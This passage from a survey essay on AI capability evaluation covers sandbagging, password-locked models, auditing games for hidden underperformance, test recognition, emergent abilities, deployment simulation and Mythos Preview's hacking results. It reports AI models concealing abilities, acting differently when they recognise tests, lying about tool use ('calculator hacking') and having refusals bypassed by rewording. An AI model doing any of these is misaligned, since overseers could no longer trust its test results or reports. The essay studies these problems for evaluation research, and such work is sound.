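McFadyen and colleagues scored models generously in one respect, by counting a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was right. In half of the main runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. How realistic the feedback is depends on the task. Someone breaking into a computer can usually see whether an attempt has worked, but someone asking an obscure chemistry question often can't tell whether the answer is right.

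Stronger models also do not always benefit more from extra computation. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) studied agents stuck partway through a task. Extra computation had an estimated effect of 0.131 for the weakest of six models, but 0.010 for GPT-5.6 and 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, too small to distinguish from zero. Supplying missing information still helped all six on the hardest cases. This is compatible with the institute's results, since a large budget can help a model try several approaches even if more thinking at one sticking point does not help.

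*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested AI agents on both attacking and defending computer systems. Success on the attacking tasks rose with the budget, though unevenly. On the defensive tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score and cost less than some lower-scoring runs, because agents often spent money on more searches after overlooking the important clue.

A single score at one token limit is hard to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against tokens. The low end shows what a person with little money could get from the model, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could.

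### Tasks that nobody tried

Better prompts and larger budgets help only if a test for the capability exists. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a general model accepts any input, so whole areas of skill can stay unknown until someone happens to try an input that reveals them. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who a year later made his remark about needing a million users.

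AI Dungeon is a game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, because the fine-tuned model still had GPT-3's general abilities. A test that covered only fantasy role-playing would have missed this.

Ganguli and colleagues also ran an experiment with recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Developers normally build these systems specifically for that task, but the researchers found that ordinary language models worked better as simple recommenders the larger they were, with very little effort and almost no training data for the task.

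Tests can also miss capabilities in models that don't generate text. Wiedemer and colleagues reported in 2025 that a video generator could solve visual tasks nobody had trained it to do. A tester who judged such a model only by the quality of its videos would have had no reason to try those tasks.

These cases need no hidden skill in any deep sense. The models would have shown the ability to the first person who asked competently.

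### Abilities that training hides

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites growing evidence that this training often hides an ability without removing it. For example, GPT-4V refused to profile the owners of photos, but these refusals largely disappeared when Tömekçe and colleagues reworded the request. A tester who counts refusals as failures will underestimate what the model can do. Similarly, users who repeated their author-naming tests on Claude Opus 4.8 could not tell whether the model had lost the skill or was withholding it.

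*Sandbagging*, which is harder to see than a refusal, is when a model conceals its true ability, for instance by giving wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this to pass an audit, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. It could also arise by accident, from a botched attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. More speculatively, a capable model with goals of its own might underperform to avoid restrictions.

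#### Getting hidden abilities back

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden capabilities, so Greenblatt and colleagues made artificial ones. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Because they knew the ability was there, they could check how much of it a tester could recover without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others too, as long as the researchers had used the same kind of training to hide the ability in those subjects.

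The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weak model supplied them, the locked model improved but often stayed far below its real level. This is a problem when a model is better than its testers, since they may have no good demonstrations to give it. Rewarding correct answers without demonstrations often worked, but it failed if the model's first attempts were so bad that there was almost nothing to reward.

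The experiments may make hidden capabilities look too easy to recover, because a password is a simpler lock than anything likely to arise by itself. When the researchers built a lock into small models from the start of training, breaking it took two to four times as much data as when they added it afterwards.

#### Finding out which models are hiding something

Detecting that a model has hidden an ability is a different problem from recovering that ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic staged a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and the other team had to work out which ones they were.

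The investigators first read transcripts, varied their prompts and monitored the models' internal activity. After 160 hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They had flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two guilty ones. The innocent models looked suspicious because the opposing team had given them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives. When the investigators could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

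Yet training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model. It did not reveal which models had been underperforming, because some of the others improved too. This matters little to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a routine precaution.

The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. Training on other tasks did not work, and Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found little benefit from examples in subjects they had left unlocked. The best available method therefore requires a tester who already suspects the capability and knows what a good answer looks like, so it can't be used to find abilities nobody suspects.

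These results come from a few models that researchers trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging by today's models. Methods that read a model's internal activity might eventually help more. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews research on these methods and reports that their success varies by model and often does not carry over from one kind of deception to another.

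#### Knowing that it is a test

A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to recognise them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models often can. They built a way to measure this ability. It also shows how easily models recognise a particular test, so its designers can make it look more like ordinary use.

When a model recognises a test, testers can no longer assume that it behaves the same way elsewhere. It could do better in the test, as a student might by trying harder in an exam, or it could do worse. For dangerous capabilities, the harmful case is a model that does worse in the test than it would for a user.

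### The dispute over sudden jumps

Tests of one model can also mislead people about the next. A model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text, falls predictably with scale, but Ganguli and colleagues warned that particular skills can improve abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. The researchers compare this to forecasting, where a season's average weather is much easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

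*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the word *emergent* for abilities that only larger models have, and argues that they could not have been predicted by extending the trend from smaller ones. It lists dozens of examples. One of them, a test of word meanings, shows how easy it is to misread a failure. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design or training method might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, later did better than guessing.

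Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. The arithmetic of the ten-digit sum applies to any task in which ten independent steps must all succeed.

| Chance of getting each step right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

A tester with 100 such tasks would most likely see no successes when the model gets each step right 50% of the time, and one or none at 60%. The model would appear unable to do the task at all, even though its success rate on each step was improving steadily.

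The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less dramatic. Suppose the answers have three digits and the model gets each digit right independently. Scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. That is still a steep climb, but per-digit accuracy would have been rising before the jump in whole-answer scores.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had raised the possibility that giving credit only for exactly correct answers hides gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that larger models assigned steadily higher probability to the correct answers, even at sizes where the official score was still close to chance. They thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because sudden improvements also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to produce a long answer.

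*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice tests using measures that give credit for partial confidence in the right answer. Even on these measures, performance stayed flat until the models' loss fell below a certain level, and then began to rise.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) identifies chance as another factor. When researchers trained models on addition repeatedly from different random starting points, the results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even with a continuous measure. Two runs with the same budget could therefore produce models with quite different abilities.

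*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in capability but not all of them, which seems right. Testers can sometimes detect an emerging skill by giving partial credit or recording the probability a model assigns to the right answer. A lack of progress on these measures is better evidence that a skill is not emerging than the same result on an all-or-nothing score, but it does not guarantee that the next model will fail too.

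### Forecasting from smaller models

If some skills improve steadily while test scores stay flat, a developer might be able to predict them before training a larger model. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by fine-tuning small models on a task they could not yet do. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller size than untuned ones. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data to estimate how large a model would need to be to succeed without any.

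Researchers have in some cases correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation as the ones they studied would have a skill. This is better than waiting to find out, but developers often increase computation by more than that from one model to the next. OpenAI used about 13 times as much computation for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as for the 13-billion version, and most of the improvement in adding numbers happened between those two.

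Forecasts of test accuracy can be good under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, in which accuracy on twelve popular tests followed a simple curve. The researchers fitted the curve at a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, then extended it to other ratios.

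Real models are less predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of such curves reliably predict results beyond the data used to fit them, and an earlier finding that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially in skill. The mix of training data accounts for some of this. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same mix have similar abilities whenever they reach the same loss, although a lower loss does not always mean a better score on a given task.

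In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of openly available models to predict how accuracy would change. They did not assume a particular shape of curve, because some skills level off with scale and a few get worse. Across 66 tasks the network's average error was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data. The error on a single task can still be large, and that may be the only task relevant to a dangerous skill.

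These methods all forecast scores on existing tests. A developer could have used them in 2025 to estimate how well its next model would identify who wrote anonymous texts, but only if someone had already thought to test for that ability.

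## How much of what a model can do a test suite covers

Developers mostly test for capabilities that someone has already written down. The *coverage* of a test suite is the share of a model's capabilities, or of its later uses, that the tests sample. Nobody can calculate coverage of capabilities, because nobody has a complete list of what a general model can do. Coverage of uses is easier to study, because developers can sample what people ask their existing models.

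### What is on the lists

The largest developers publish *safety frameworks*, which set out the capabilities they test for, when they test, and what they will do depending on the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model.

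OpenAI keeps a separate list of risks that it understands less well, such as models that replicate themselves, hide their abilities or get around safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Identifying anonymous authors would probably not count as severe, because it usually harms one person at a time, even though the harm is irreversible. The requirement that a danger be measurable is also hard to apply to unanticipated capabilities, because nobody can test for a capability before someone has thought of it.

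The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training make known kinds, and replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds. The other two concern AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. None specifically covers cyberattacks, so the two companies' lists differ even on a well-known danger.

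The frameworks of Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft work in much the same way, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The developer specifies dangerous capabilities in advance, and assessors check whether the model has any of them. They typically test whether it can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks, and whether it can do AI research autonomously. Some developers also test for deception.

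OpenAI's three tracked areas, Anthropic's four thresholds and the Forum's typical subjects do not include inferring people's private traits, working out where a photo was taken or identifying who wrote a text. This is partly deliberate. Anthropic says its policy covers only catastrophic risks, and that its usage rules and research on social effects deal with other concerns. Short lists are also practical, because some tests take a lot of time and expertise. In exercises the Forum describes, novices work through a mock version of the steps in a biological attack, some with a model and some without. No developer could run a test like that for every skill a model might have.

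Lists also tend to grow more detailed without becoming broader. Several revisions that Anthropic (2026) records refined existing subjects. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for AI research in two and added another for helping state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

#### Privacy in system cards

System cards cover more than the frameworks do, but they have covered these skills inconsistently. OpenAI's GPT-4V card reported a test of photo location. The o3 card left out photo location but covered requests to identify people. That kind of test measures whether a model refuses requests the developer anticipated. It doesn't measure how accurate the model would be if someone got around the refusal.

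A 2026 list of misbehaviours has the same gap. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of the GPT-5 series, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, drawn partly from the refusal and safety categories in recent OpenAI system cards. The list includes harassment, extremism, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tools, but not profiling people, locating them or identifying them from their writing.

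#### Inferring what nobody tested

Developers can partly fill such gaps by inference. The Forum describes *relative capability assessments*, in which developers presume a new model is safe if it scores consistently lower on general and specialist tests than an older, acceptably safe model. This works if narrow skills rise and fall with general ones, but the Forum warns that models with similar general scores can differ in narrow areas, and that a new ability such as operating a computer may need its own assessment.

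Even a skill as narrow as naming who wrote a text can vary with the kind of text. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 on short stories but less than half as well on the private ICML reviews. Someone who had compared them only on stories would have badly misjudged how they compared on reviews.

### What a clean sample rules out

A developer could instead sample real conversations and look for trouble. Suppose it reads *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of some behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in a share *p* of all conversations, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample is given by

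(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound.

With 100,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.003%, so a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have 3,000 cases a day. The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every case. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

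The 3/*n* rule applies to a behaviour that someone is looking for. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance of meeting something that is not yet on the list. It goes back to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many species they have not yet seen.

Suppose someone reads 10,000 transcripts, lists every capability the model shows in them, and finds 12 capabilities that each appear in only one transcript. The estimated chance that the next transcript will show an unlisted capability is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This estimate comes from treating each transcript in turn as the next one and the other 9,999 as those already read. A transcript adds something new only if it contains a capability found in no other transcript, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 if the 12 capabilities are in different transcripts.

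On the same imaginary service, 0.12% is 120,000 conversations a day. The estimate does not show whether they involve one fairly common skill or thousands of very rare ones. It also depends on how the reader counts, because there is no agreed unit. Someone who records every poem as "poetry" will have fewer one-off entries than someone who lists sonnets and limericks separately.

#### New kinds of use

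Both calculations assume that future conversations will resemble the sampled ones. Users who think of a new kind of use break that assumption.

As an invented example, suppose one conversation in a million asks who wrote an anonymous text. A sample of 100,000 conversations will most likely contain no such request, which gives an upper bound of 3,000 requests a day on the service above. The true figure is 100, so the bound is correct. Then a journalist reports that a new model is good at this, and the share rises to one in a thousand, or 100,000 requests a day, more than 30 times the old bound. Reading ten million of the old conversations would not have helped, because they all took place before the change.

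The Good-Turing estimate fails for the same reason. The 12 one-off capabilities depend on what users happened to ask for in the collected transcripts. If nobody had yet pasted in an unpublished essay and asked who wrote it, author naming would not be among the 12, however good the model already was at it.

### Applying the statistics to models

#### Rare failures

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of a much larger test from a small one. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

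A language model can give different replies to the same query, so a query it refuses once may get a harmful answer on another try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If every query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that 50,000 queries will produce at least one is over 99%.

The riskiest queries matter most, and a small test probably does not include them. To estimate how risky they would be, Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

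ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended the line. The forecast for the worst query among *n* is the score at which *S* equals 1/*n*.

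The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude without refusal training to write up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and gave falsely reassuring forecasts 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

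Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would write one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many complete replies and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

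This is useful for a developer that knows which behaviour it fears and has realistic queries to test with. Jones and colleagues say they studied only changes in the number of queries, and that attackers may adapt and other users may try models in new settings. Their largest test was only about a thousand times the size of the smallest sample, whereas billions of queries is a million or more times the size of a typical test set.

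#### Unseen theorems

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems a model knows, using a method related to the Good-Turing estimate. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 theorems, checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. Models named some theorems, such as Pythagoras' theorem, over and over, so the rare answers provided most of the information about theorems they knew but had not named.

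Let *n*₁ be the number of theorems named exactly once, *n*₂ the number named exactly twice, and so on. If the researchers collected *t* times as many further answers, the expected number of new theorems would be

*t n*₁ − *t*² *n*₂ + *t*³ *n*₃ − …

When *t* is larger than 1, the later terms grow quickly and the total fluctuates widely. Li and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version, which gives the later terms less weight and stops after at most ten terms. The table gives their results for five of the nine models.

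| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 but had a higher estimated total. Li and colleagues say that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge. These five models expressed 59% to 84% on the theorem task, and the lower figures come mostly from other tasks.

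The totals are hard to take as literal counts of the theorems each model knew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet surely knew more than 201, since an ordinary mathematics degree covers about that many. The method estimates how many different theorems a model would eventually name if given the same prompt repeatedly, and some models repeat themselves much more than others. Clearer prompts that asked for more theorems at a time raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. The estimate doesn't cover what Claude could say if asked about an obscure theorem by name, because that would be a different prompt.

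Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part. The totals in the table assume 100 times as many further answers, far beyond the range they checked.

Theorems are also among the easiest kinds of knowledge to count, because they have names and reference works list them. Li and colleagues point out that naming a theorem is different from understanding it. Capabilities in general are even harder to count than proof techniques, which Li and colleagues say would themselves be hard to count automatically.

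### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published the largest attempt so far to test models on a realistic sample of their uses. Their method, *deployment simulation*, starts with real conversations between users and an older model. The researchers pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the new model reply.

An automated audit then searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models grade them for known kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers apply the same graders to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

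The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dated August 2025 to March 2026. The sample included only conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

#### Did the forecasts work?

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, a type of banned content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the scores could not show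 a change. Including smaller changes narrowed the gap, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The simulation was less impressive at forecasting how common each fault would be. A naive forecaster could assume that each fault will be as common in the new model as in the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption on 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It beat the assumption on 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The table gives rates for a selection of categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

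| Misbehaviour | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming work is finished when it is not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast was about 21 times too low and in the wrong direction.

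To find out why the largest errors occurred, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations with its own users. The user messages were then identical to those in the live product, so any remaining discrepancy came from differences between the simulation and the product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a technical mismatch in how they generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

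The researchers were unusually open about their mistakes. They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, improved the method after release, and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. They later found two errors, and correcting them made the simulation look worse against both the naive assumption and the challenging prompts. They say the final comparison with the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation.

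#### Realism

Replayed conversations are hard to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would therefore have little chance to do so in replayed conversations.

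Tasks that use tools are harder to replay, because the new model may request a file or web page that the old one never opened. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses, giving it a copy of the original code and records of earlier responses. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones chose the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

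Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time.

#### What the replays leave out

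Williams and colleagues report that an audit using their simulation would have found one new fault, calculator hacking, before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. For GPT-5.4, they checked about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would notice a type only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. This let them rule out any new type that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. The 3/*n* rule, where *n* is the number of conversations, would have given a bound nearly seven times lower, because it assumes that a single case is enough for detection.

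Rare disasters can easily fall below that limit. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

For finding unanticipated capabilities, a larger gap is that the method tests for misbehaviour. A correct answer to "who wrote this?" is not a fault in any of the 20 categories, so the graders would have passed it. The automated audit was designed to find new forms of misalignment, and a polite, accurate answer does not look like one.

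Old conversations also cannot contain uses that nobody had tried. They probably contain too few uses that people tried and gave up on, since users stop asking for things that do not work. A new model is most likely to surprise people at these two kinds of tasks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that past traffic may not match the traffic of a more capable model, and say that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

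Conversations in which earlier models failed could still help reveal new abilities. Kelsey Piper had pasted unpublished writing into earlier models, which failed to identify her as the author. A developer that replayed such conversations and looked for things only the new model could do might have noticed the improvement before release. The developer would need graders that look for new abilities as well as faults, and a way to check whether a name was correct. The ability to work out where a photo was taken would be harder to catch in OpenAI's sample, which leaves out attached files and so presumably most photos.

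### Searching for capabilities

Another approach is to invent tasks that users have not tried. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", make up tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist is given some of the tasks already found and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions, examples and a program for marking the answers. It discards proposals too similar to existing ones. The subject attempts the rest several times, and the system records each family as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

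With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families in 25 groups, including puzzles, code, legal questions and creative writing. Each task cost about ten cents. GPT-4o could solve a logic riddle with 17 clues but sometimes failed to do three sums in a row. None of these findings is as important as discovering that a model can identify strangers.

The number of discoveries depended heavily on which model acted as the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that role, the search found 2,873 new families for the same subject, and the tasks were more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. Repeated runs with the same scientist produced similar collections, which Lu and colleagues treat as a sign that the method is stable. It also means that repeating a search is unlikely to find what it missed, and they recommend using several different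 scientists.

About 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from exhausted. This figure is not a Good-Turing estimate of how often users would encounter something new, because the proposals were meant to be original, unlike ordinary users' requests.

#### Checking the findings

In an online survey by Lu and colleagues, people judged 92.2% of the tasks that GPT-4o had set itself to be clear and valid. The automated marking mostly agreed with people's marking (0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), but it passed too many wrong answers and was least reliable on the hardest tasks.

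One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. The scientist described a solid from the front, side and top, and GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid. Lu and colleagues present this as a surprising success at spatial reasoning. However, the front view has a square with a triangle on top, which a plain pyramid would not produce, and the answer gives the object's height as both three units and five. The description seems inconsistent, so there may be no right answer. A surprising success needs more checking than an ordinary one, because a faulty task or a lenient marker can also produce it.

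This kind of search can't test some capabilities even if the scientist model proposes them. For example, the model could easily propose the task "name the author of this text", but it would have to supply a text. It could quote something famous, but the subject may remember who wrote it. If it wrote something new, there would be no human author to name. Testing the skill requires unpublished writing by real people whose names the tester knows.

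#### Expert red teams

People with specialist knowledge can supply such material. A *red team* is a group that tries to make a system fail or do something dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum reports that expert red teams take longer than automated tests but can explore complicated scenarios in more depth, and their members can judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. But red teams usually start from a threat the developer has already chosen, so a team of biologists may learn a lot about what a model can do in biology without finding out whether it can work out where a photo was taken.

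Automated red teaming has a similar limit. Lu and colleagues note that existing systems find new ways to attack a model's safeguards but do not create the kinds of task that might reveal an unknown capability. Such systems can at least search efficiently. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write the attacks. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the choice made a large difference, they were correct 79% of the time.

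A small team also has fewer ideas than the public. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a goal for its own red team to become better at this than all those outsiders combined. This suggests that Anthropic did not think its team had reached that level. Outsiders may also have data that a developer lacks, such as the private ICML reviews that Desai and colleagues used.

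## Whether the lesson carries over to dangerous capabilities

Users found that models could name authors. They might also find, after a developer has tested and released a model, that it can help to build a weapon or break into a power company. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues forecast dangerous surprises from harmless ones such as arithmetic. Author naming supports a similar argument by analogy:

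1. Nobody is known to have trained models to name authors, so the ability looks like a by-product of general training.
2. Dangerous abilities can be by-products too.
3. Tests measure a by-product only if someone thinks to look for it.
4. So users may discover a dangerous ability in a released model, as they discovered author naming.

The fourth step also requires assuming that developers have not looked in the right place and that users would notice what the developers missed.

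### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to hack?

Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good test of the second step. It is very good at breaking into software, which takes two skills: finding a *vulnerability* (a flaw that makes an attack possible) and writing an *exploit* (code that uses the flaw to crash a program or take it over).

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. The team also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects, and Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs while Opus 4.6 took full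 control of none.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit software flaws, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That is plausible, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the same code.

But "explicitly" does not rule out all training that could teach hacking. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post by someone who also trains models, speculates without direct evidence that Anthropic turned its cyber safety tests into training tasks. Anthropic's testers had already built environments in which a model could practise attacks, so converting them would have been easy. A model could also learn some hacking from tasks meant to teach something else, if getting around a restriction helped it finish them.

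A later model, Claude Opus 5 (released in July), provides better evidence. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks, yet it was better at them than Opus 4.8. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had also withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8, so the improvement looks like a by-product.

Quartz also compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which Insurance Journal (2026) describes as the publicly available Fable 5 without some of its safeguards. The two models found vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate (79.4% for Opus 5 and 80% for Mythos 5), but Opus 5 produced working exploits in 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

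Finding flaws therefore seems to come with general skill, but it is less clear where the ability to write exploits comes from. Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many general tests, so if general skill were all that mattered, their exploit scores should have been closer. Mythos 5 may have had relevant training that Opus 5 lacked, or it may be a larger model, and Anthropic's figures aren't enough to tell which.

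### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

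Three successes in ten is a rough measurement, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Opus 4.6 was already on sale and could get halfway, although the ability looks entirely new if only full completions are counted.

The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a site with industrial equipment. However, its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

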